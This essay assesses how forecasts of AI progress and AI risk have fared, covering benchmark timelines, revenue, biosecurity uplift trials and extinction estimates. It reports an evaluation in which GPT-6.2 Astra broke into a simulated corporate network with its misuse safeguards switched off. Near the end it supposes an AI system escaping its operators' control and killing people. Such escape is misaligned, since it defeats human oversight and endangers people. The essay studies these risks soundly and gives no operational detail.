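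The experts' answers in that wave were also hard to reconcile. Their forecast for the end of 2026 implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. At that rate it would pass eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median date was 2030. They had little evidence for so sharp a slowdown, though one is possible, and the medians of two separate questions don't have to describe one consistent path. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was much more consistent with their own short-term forecast. They expected faster progress than the experts on this question, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected slower progress.

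Superforecasters seem to have learned from their earlier errors. The panel's first and eighth waves both included a question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. Because the same people answered twice, a change in who took part can't explain the shift, though it might in the surveys of AI researchers. Nobody can check whether the new forecasts are more accurate until 2040.

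The panel did better than the surveyed researchers on famous mathematics problems, though it was still cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. The surveyed researchers gave even odds of a comparable achievement by around 2054. The panel's question may still resolve "no" for its earliest date, the end of 2027, despite the Navier–Stokes solution. Its rule requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to report a solution, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the question does resolve "no", an analyst who scores it by that rule would credit sceptics for an administrative delay.

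Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies may prove too high. Of the five forecasts Todd made as a panellist and later checked, three are so far within Todd's ranges and two were much too slow.

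### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, made the opposite error on most measures, predicting faster progress than occurred. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and soon surpasses people at everything. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so that a year of real time covered about eight months of the story. By July 2026 they had raised the preliminary figure to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90% from a later update.

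The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, six months after publication, compared with about two months in the scenario. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

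The grade for the forecast of coding time horizons depends on which prediction we use. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace that the forecast's model should have produced, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. The published graph is the fairer standard, because readers in 2025 had nothing else to rely on.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work but did not choose a flattering method. Their main figure averages over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median 84%, but they considered both less informative.

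A scenario can't be scored for calibration because it describes one path without giving probabilities for the alternatives. Todd explains that *AI 2027* described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. The most likely date comes before the median when a forecaster thinks long delays are possible but progress can't be much faster than expected. So the authors should have expected events to lag behind their story more often than not, and a pace of 65–75% doesn't contradict their beliefs.

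Some cautious forecasts were much further off, including the panel's forecast for FrontierMath. In summer 2025 the median expert expected the score to reach 75% at the end of 2030, about five and a half years later. The score passed 75% within about 15 months, so progress was at least four times as fast as expected. This is one of the panel's worst misses, and its typical error was surely smaller. But on this measure, readers who thought *AI 2027* absurdly fast and the panel's median sensible would have been further from the truth.

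Even the scenario's revenue forecast was too low by 2026. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion.

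## How forecasts about AI dangers have held up

Risk analysts care about benchmark scores mainly as signs of danger, but experts have also forecast the danger itself. Some of these forecasts concern abilities, such as breaking into a company's network. Others concern the damage people do with those abilities, or catastrophes as large as human extinction. Analysts can now score some forecasts of abilities but very few of damage, and the years since the 2022 tournament provide almost no evidence for judging forecasts of extinction.

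### OpenAI's risk ratings

Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated the chance that OpenAI's ratings of four dangerous abilities would rise by the end of 2025. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, so three of the four questions have results.

| Ability | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Acting autonomously | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
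| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three questions are too few to show that the respondents were miscalibrated. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated panel would see all three ratings rise about 12% of the time. If the same advances drive all three, that chance could be as high as 30%. The average also depends heavily on the weapons question, which the organisers had to resolve after OpenAI replaced its framework. Without that question, the average improves to 0.14.

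The weapons forecast seems to have gone wrong because of the word "or" in the definition. A model could reach the High level by helping an expert develop a novel threat, or by helping anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat of any kind. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued against the first possibility, and they were probably right about it. But they gave too little weight to the second, which was enough on its own.

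Three-quarters of these respondents gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People can therefore be very worried about AI in the long run and still underestimate a particular dangerous ability when forecasting a year ahead.

### When models would match virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a larger study of dangerous AI abilities, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions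 about what AI could do, some combined with safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

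Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the listed abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

This was a bad miss, though not quite as bad as it looks. The study covered thirteen scenarios, and the ones AI reached early attract the most attention. If the panel had correctly given each a 5% chance of coming true within a year, and the scenarios were independent, two or more would still come true about 14% of the time. Part of the error was also in judging what existing models could do. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers tested the models against virologists only after seeing the forecasts, so participants had to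 guess how good the models already were as well as how fast they would improve.

AI matched the virologists sooner than the experts expected, which should have raised their estimate of the danger. An expert's overall forecast has to be an average of the forecasts with and without this ability, weighted by how likely the ability is. If the risk is 1.5% with it and 0.3% overall, the expert can't have given the ability more than a 20% chance of arriving in time, even if the risk without it is zero. Once AI had the ability, an expert with those numbers should have raised the forecast for 2028 to about 1.5%. Medians from separate questions need not fit together this neatly, but the forecast should clearly have gone up.

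A later panel's forecasts showed no such rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which began after o3's result. The panel's median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The two panels had different members, which may partly explain why the forecast did not rise. A test score may also seem much more alarming while it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved it. Either way, the 1.5% figure was a poor predictor of what experts would think when the condition came true.

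### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The members of the later panel also forecast the results of an experiment, so their answers are unusually easy to check. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use the internet but no AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

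Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. The table compares these results with the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates. They were nearly right about the people who had no AI, but they misjudged the effect of AI. If each member of the AI group had a 16% chance of success, the chance of four or fewer successes would be only about 0.4%.

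The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. A ratio of two medians may not match the typical panellist's view, and the groups were small. Still, the ranking of the groups depends on whether the analyst scores the success rates or the benefit from AI, and the benefit is what matters for judging the danger of AI.

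The trial by Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. With only nine successes in total, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its designers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, which proved too optimistic. In the AI group, 69% of people managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data rule out the forecast that 27% of the AI group would succeed, but not the forecast that AI would double a novice's chances.

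The trial doesn't contradict the High rating on OpenAI's scale either, because that rating rested on GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial ended. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a fully equipped lab and divided the work into separate tasks, so participants faced fewer obstacles than a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

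Answering questions about biology and doing biology are evidently different skills. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training who used AI performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory, however, novices often couldn't tell when a model had suggested the wrong DNA sequence or reagent. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

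Forecasters underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a test, and they overestimated how many novices would succeed at lab work with a model's help. The first error was about a test score, though Epoch AI, apparently referring to the virology study, says it found that experts drastically underestimated the help AI gives. Forecasters had little better evidence when they answered, since *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, had found the existing studies immature and often speculative or methodologically limited.

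Learning the results changed the panel's view of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. It would be hard to tell those two rates apart with a trial of the same size, because with 77 people and a true rate of 7%, chance alone would often produce a result anywhere from 4% to 10%.

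### Hacking tests

Tests for computer attacks can be much more realistic than tests for biological danger, because a model can carry out a computer attack itself, whereas biological danger depends on what a person can do with the model's advice.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the strongest result so far. The Institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with good security and no deliberately planted way in. Without human help, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

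Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. The Institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This expert forecast failed, but nobody can score it because de Zoete gave no date or probability.

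The Institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for hacking. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's rating was Low. OpenAI has since changed its scale, so the two ratings aren't strictly comparable, but the AI Digest question about a rise from Low to Medium clearly covered only the start of the increase. Models still haven't mastered every kind of attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware, success on the hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

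Even this result came from a test that was easier than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The Institute had also switched off the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A real attacker would have to get the model's help despite these refusals, then attack a network whose owners may notice and respond. A forecast that models will gain an ability can therefore come true years before the damage that people fear, or without that damage ever happening.

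### Forecasts of damage

Panels have made hardly any forecasts about damage from AI that analysts can now score. Half of the AI Digest survey measured a company's ratings and revenue, and public opinion, although Epoch AI describes that half as concerning real-world effects, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The resolved AI questions from the 2022 tournament measured progress rather than damage.

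The closest thing to a predicted shock that failed to arrive was a jump in public concern about technology. A few AI Digest respondents thought that by the end of 2025 more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, because of lost jobs and fears about AI safety. The actual share was about 0.6%. Those respondents overestimated how quickly the public would react, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm AI had done.

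Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to judge even after the deadline passes. The two forecasts for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 were 0.3% and 1.5%. If none happens, the outcome will favour the lower forecast by only about 1.01 to 1 (0.997 to 0.985). If the yearly risks stayed the same, it would take about 190 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, provided investigators could agree that people had caused it.

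### Extinction by 2100

Extinction forecasts are even harder to judge in hindsight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in its tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

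More than four years have passed since most participants made their first forecasts, and humanity still exists. To see how much this favours the superforecasters, suppose that the risk is the same every year. If P is the total probability over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of surviving the first t years is

(1 − P)^(t/78).

For four years, the ratio of the two groups' survival probabilities is

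(0.9962 / 0.97)^(4/78) ≈ 1.0014.

The evidence so far favours the superforecasters by about 1.001 to 1. An observer who began undecided between the two figures would now be 50.03% confident in the superforecasters' lower one. If humanity survives to 2100, the ratio will rise only to 1.027 and the observer's confidence to 50.7%. Extinction by then would favour the experts by about eight to one, but no one would be alive to assess the forecasts.

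The medians are also less reliable than they seem. In the organisers' survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The effect was probably smaller for superforecasters and experts, who have more practice with such numbers or have thought more about the subject, but the tournament didn't test this. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

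Neither humanity's survival nor accuracy on short-run questions has so far done much to show which group of forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and forecasts of long-term risk. In the biology survey, the 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median 0.18% chance of an outbreak, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. But ten of the 15 were superforecasters, so the lower figure may reflect that group's views more than any link between accuracy and low estimates of risk.

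In the tournament, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Their skill at predicting forecasts shows that they understood other people's opinions, which is useful only if those opinions are accurate.

### Why the risk is unlikely to be constant

Few people who worry about AI believe the risk is constant, though assuming so makes the arithmetic easy. They fear systems much more capable than those of 2022, so they expect most of the danger to come later. Someone who gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 could consistently have put almost none of that probability before 2027, in which case four years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

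The superforecasters didn't assume constant risk either. Their median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. Spreading the 0.38% evenly over the whole period would put about 0.04% before the end of 2030, nearly 400 times what they forecast.

The risk could also peak and then decline, if the most dangerous period is when people first build superhuman systems and haven't yet learned to control them. Quiet years during that period would be more informative than quiet years now, but they would still be weak evidence against a low forecast. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 gives at least a 97% chance of surviving to any earlier date, so no quiet period before then can count against that forecast by more than about 1.03 to 1.

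### Events that could separate the two views

Better evidence has to come from events short of extinction to which the two groups give clearly different probabilities. For example, one of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by nine to one, and if not, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1.

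That question concerns the speed of AI progress rather than the danger, but the two are linked. When superforecasters assumed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimated probability of extinction by 2100, to at least 1.5%, half the experts' figure. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about when such systems will arrive, and the experts' forecasts of AI progress since 2022 were more accurate. By their own reasoning, the superforecasters should now be more worried than they were, unless they have since found other reasons for reassurance.

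The remaining disagreement is about whether powerful AI would kill people. The tournament's short-run questions were badly suited to resolving it, because the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When both sides give an event the same probability, even a surprising outcome can't favour either of them.

Organisers would need to look for questions on which the two sides differ. The Reactor Safety Study broke accidents into steps, and doing the same here could help. An AI catastrophe would probably require a system with dangerous abilities, safeguards that fail, and damage that people can't contain, and each of these can happen on a small scale first. Suppose, for illustration, that worried forecasters give a 30% chance that an AI system will escape its operators' control and cause at least 100 deaths by 2032, and that sceptics give 5%. Such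 an incident would favour the worried group by six to one. If none occurred by then, that would favour the sceptics by about 1.4 to 1, far more than humanity's survival ever could.

Experiments can serve the same purpose before any harm occurs. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the novice trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median forecast probability of an outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. After a real repeat, an analyst can compare the panellists' new forecasts with what they said they would forecast. This is worth checking because experts had associated the result of the virology test with a fivefold increase in risk, yet the next panel's median was unchanged after that result occurred.

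Incidents will be harder to interpret because people respond to them. A serious cyberattack could show that the worried forecasters were right about the danger, but it might also lead governments to impose controls that make a later catastrophe less likely. Forecasters should therefore state in advance how likely they think each incident is and how much it would change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

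## Which question designs and group procedures would have done better

Some errors in past AI forecasts came from the questions and procedures rather than from the experts. Organisers decide how to word a question, what background to supply, how to combine the answers, and whether the experts confer. Randomised comparisons show that wording can shift the answers by decades, but they rarely show which wording is more accurate, because that also requires known outcomes. The case for most improvements therefore rests on the kinds of error panels have made, or on research in other fields.

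### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts randomly assigns its survey respondents to name years or to give probabilities for fixed years, and those who give probabilities consistently forecast later dates. In the raw 2023 answers, reported in Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, the median answer from people who named years was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The median answers from people who gave probabilities were 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

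Forecasts for a single job show the same effect. About 85% of the people who named years gave 2043 or earlier as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople. Only about half of the people who gave probabilities put the chance by 2043 at 50% or more.

Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The results so far are mixed. Asking experts to name years would probably have reduced the error in the mathematics forecasts, which were too late. In 2023, however, that wording put HLMI 17 years away, compared with 24 when both wordings were pooled, a difference of a factor of about 1.4. Levermore found that bringing the 2016 forecasts forward by a similar factor, 1.5, made them less accurate over the next five and a half years. This wording would therefore probably have done worse at first and better later.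 Analysts could test this without a new survey by scoring the published answers to each wording separately on tasks whose outcomes are now clear.

The nearest fixed date in the questions was usually ten years away, so almost none of the fixed-year probabilities respondents gave in 2023 can be scored before 2033. If organisers also asked about two and five years ahead, analysts could score those answers soon, without having to estimate probabilities from a fitted curve.

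### Tasks or occupations

The surveys also describe the end point of automation in two ways. HLMI is about tasks, while full automation of labour is about occupations and means that someone could build machines to do each one better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and full automation by 2116. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

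Several differences between the questions could explain the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have taken "automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the instructions ruled this out. Organisers could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time for randomly chosen respondents.

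Neither date can be scored yet, so no one knows which question produces better forecasts. If both describe the same event, at least one set of answers is wrong by decades. Adamczewski recommends combining them, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This stops readers from quoting only the more convenient date, which matters because the HLMI figure has been far more widely reported. But averaging two inconsistent forecasts doesn't make either right. A better remedy would be to ask the same people both questions, point out any conflict and let them revise their answers.

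### Fitting curves and pooling answers

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, but the distribution has only two parameters, so it generally can't match all three exactly. The fitting method also gives an error of five percentage points the same weight at 50% as at 99%, although the error at 99% changes the odds far more. Some of the fitted curves therefore match two of a person's answers but fit the third poorly.

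One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. If the milestone failed to arrive by then, the logarithmic penalty would be 2.3 for the respondent's own answer and 8.5 for the curve's. Adamczewski instead draws a flexible curve through all three points. This hardly changes the pooled forecast, but it matters when scoring individual experts, because a poor fit penalizes them for probabilities they never gave.

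The pooling method has a larger effect. AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities for each year. Taking the median instead gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's views are. For example, the median probability respondents gave for full automation of labour within ten years was 0%, while the mean was 6%.

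A pooled forecast of 0% is a poor guide for risk analysts, who need to know about unlikely early arrivals. It would also receive an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happened, compared with 2.8 for a forecast of 6%. The early breakthroughs in mathematics would probably have surprised readers of the mean less. But the median protects a panel from a few careless answers, and in the 2022 tournament it was much more accurate than a typical participant. Publishing both the mean and the median lets readers see whether a minority expects something very different.

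Some researchers prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to confident answers. If two experts say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but this method gives 1.0%. This extra influence is an improvement only if people who give such small numbers have good reason to. The method also fails when a fitted curve reaches practically 0% or 100%, as many did in the AI Impacts data, because that one curve then determines the result.

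A chart of panellists' best guesses leaves out much of the uncertainty, whichever method organisers choose. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between panellists and 49% from individual panellists' uncertainty about their own answers.

### Baselines, trend charts and scales

Checking the background figures just before a survey opens is probably the easiest improvement to make. The evidence comes from AI forecasting itself, where an outdated figure explains part of the AI Digest survey's error on revenue.

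A wrong baseline can also distort how organisers describe the results. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9%. Murphy and colleagues described this as more than a fourfold increase on the 2% baseline they had supplied. The same forecast is only slightly more than double the later baseline estimate of 4.1%. That estimate is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and panellists who saw such a range would have known that the current level was uncertain.

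Trend charts and proportional scales address a different error, misjudging how fast a quantity is growing. The Forecasting Research Institute collected experts' forecasts of AI time horizons in spring 2026, and the median forecasts implied that the doubling time would lengthen from about seven months to more than two years. If the survey form had displayed the implied doubling time, experts could have seen this slowdown and decided whether they meant to predict it.

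Benchmark scores need a different scale that gives more space to changes near 0% and 100%. A chart covering several years might also have led people to expect less when they predicted another leap on FrontierMath soon after OpenAI announced o3. These arguments are based on past mistakes, not on experiments with charts. Extending a trend can also produce bad forecasts, for example if carbon-capture companies announce plants but don't build them. Organisers should therefore test charts on a random half of a panel before giving them to everyone.

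### Very small probabilities

People's estimates of the probability of rare events can depend enormously on the answer format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier survey in which the Institute asked the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in N".

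The second group also saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the "1 in N" format from the effect of the examples. It also doesn't show which answer is better, since nobody can observe how often humanity goes extinct. But it does show that at least one format fails to measure a stable opinion. Someone who co-wrote the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's report replied to the post that the problem was with measuring low probabilities, not with wording in general. The panel has begun testing how sensitive its results are to wording.

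A sensible precaution is to show each expert the answer in both forms, next to a few familiar risks of different sizes, and then ask for a final figure. Organisers could test whether this helps by asking about rare events with known rates in the experts' own field, such as serious failures at large data centres. Better measurement might not reduce the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about extinction, but it would help show how much of it is real.

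### The question about "rapid" progress

A question in the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had an instructive design error. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert forecast that 23% would choose "rapid", and the organisers first reported this vote share as a probability.

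titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed how far apart the two can be. Consider a panellist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects 57 people to vote. The panellist thinks that 49 of them will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid. If it isn't, 11 will choose "rapid" anyway, because people judge the same events differently. (The post says 13 at one point, but its results follow from 11.) The expected share is

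0.23 × 49/57 + 0.77 × 11/57 ≈ 0.35.

The organisers scored answers by squared error, which favours the expected value, so this panellist's best answer was 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been the more likely of the two shares, about 20%.

The organisers' original footnote described another question, about the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". Suppose our panellist thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The table compares the answers that follow from a single belief.

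| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" collectively? | 36% |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid", scored by squared error? | 35% |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid", scored by absolute error? | about 20% |

The published figure is hard to interpret, as running the calculation backwards shows. If every panellist had reasoned in this way, with the same expected votes, an average answer of 23% would correspond to an average belief of only about 6%. If they had all misread the question as asking for a probability, it would correspond to an average belief of 23%. Some did misread it, including the superforecaster David Mathers, who acknowledged doing so. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios.

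The Forecasting Research Institute chose this design because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so the organisers can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. The Institute also trusts the panel's collective judgment more than any individual's. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.

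These reasons justify including a question about votes, but not using it alone. As titotal points out, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggests asking for the expert's own probability first. The organisers could then ask for the chance that each scenario will get the most votes, and for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid. They can score the answers about votes and use the first answer to learn what the expert believes.

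Critics also worried that the scenarios would pull forecasts upwards, because even the lowest option, the slow scenario, included household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Some panellists, by contrast, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A fourth option, in which abilities barely improve after 2025, would have satisfied both sides. Giving that option to a random half of the panel would have shown whether leaving it out raised forecasts.

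The panel's eighth wave used a clearer question design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability of such agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050.

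A reader could easily mistake a conditional probability for an overall one. If an event has an 80% chance of ever happening, and a 50% chance of happening by 2050 if it happens at all, its overall chance of happening by 2050 is 40%. Interpolating between the experts' median answers puts the overall probability at 50% only around 2057. A survey form could multiply the two probabilities and ask whether the expert accepts the result.

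### How Delphi and IDEA work

Other experts can sometimes help a colleague who lacks a relevant fact or misreads a definition, which better wording can't do. The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. Each expert reads the same briefing, then privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates a summary without names, including the arguments for unusually high or low answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle or a planned number of rounds is over. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to dominate.

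The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi procedure that allows open discussion. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

1. Experts study the evidence and answer privately. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. They look at each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. The aim is to share evidence and settle what the question means, not to reach agreement.
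3. Each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites research outside AI in which this kind of discussion made answers more accurate. Discussion would probably have prevented some of the mistakes in the AI Digest survey. Many respondents overlooked the easier way for a model to earn a High rating on weapons, and some forecast RE-Bench scores above the likely maximum. A well-informed colleague could have quickly corrected either error. Discussion is less likely to help when forecasters share a wrong expectation, as most did about mathematics.

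### What group procedures have produced on AI

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament debated in teams and could revise their forecasts, but experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the risk of extinction from AI. They may have understood each other and still disagreed, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the debate failed. The accuracy results described earlier compare groups of people, not forecasts before and after debate, so they can't show whether the debate helped. Scoring participants' initial and final forecasts on the 38 resolved questions would test this directly.

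*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. Between rounds, they saw anonymous comments and charts of everyone's answers.

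Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no additional measures. AI with dangerous capabilities was highest, at 21.5%. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and comparable damage to democracy or privacy. Assuming practical safety measures, experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

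The panel put eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more, which adds up to at least 2.1 expected catastrophes in five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most 11%. But they overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, so that chance could be much higher. If the experts had also estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, they might have noticed how high a total their separate answers implied.

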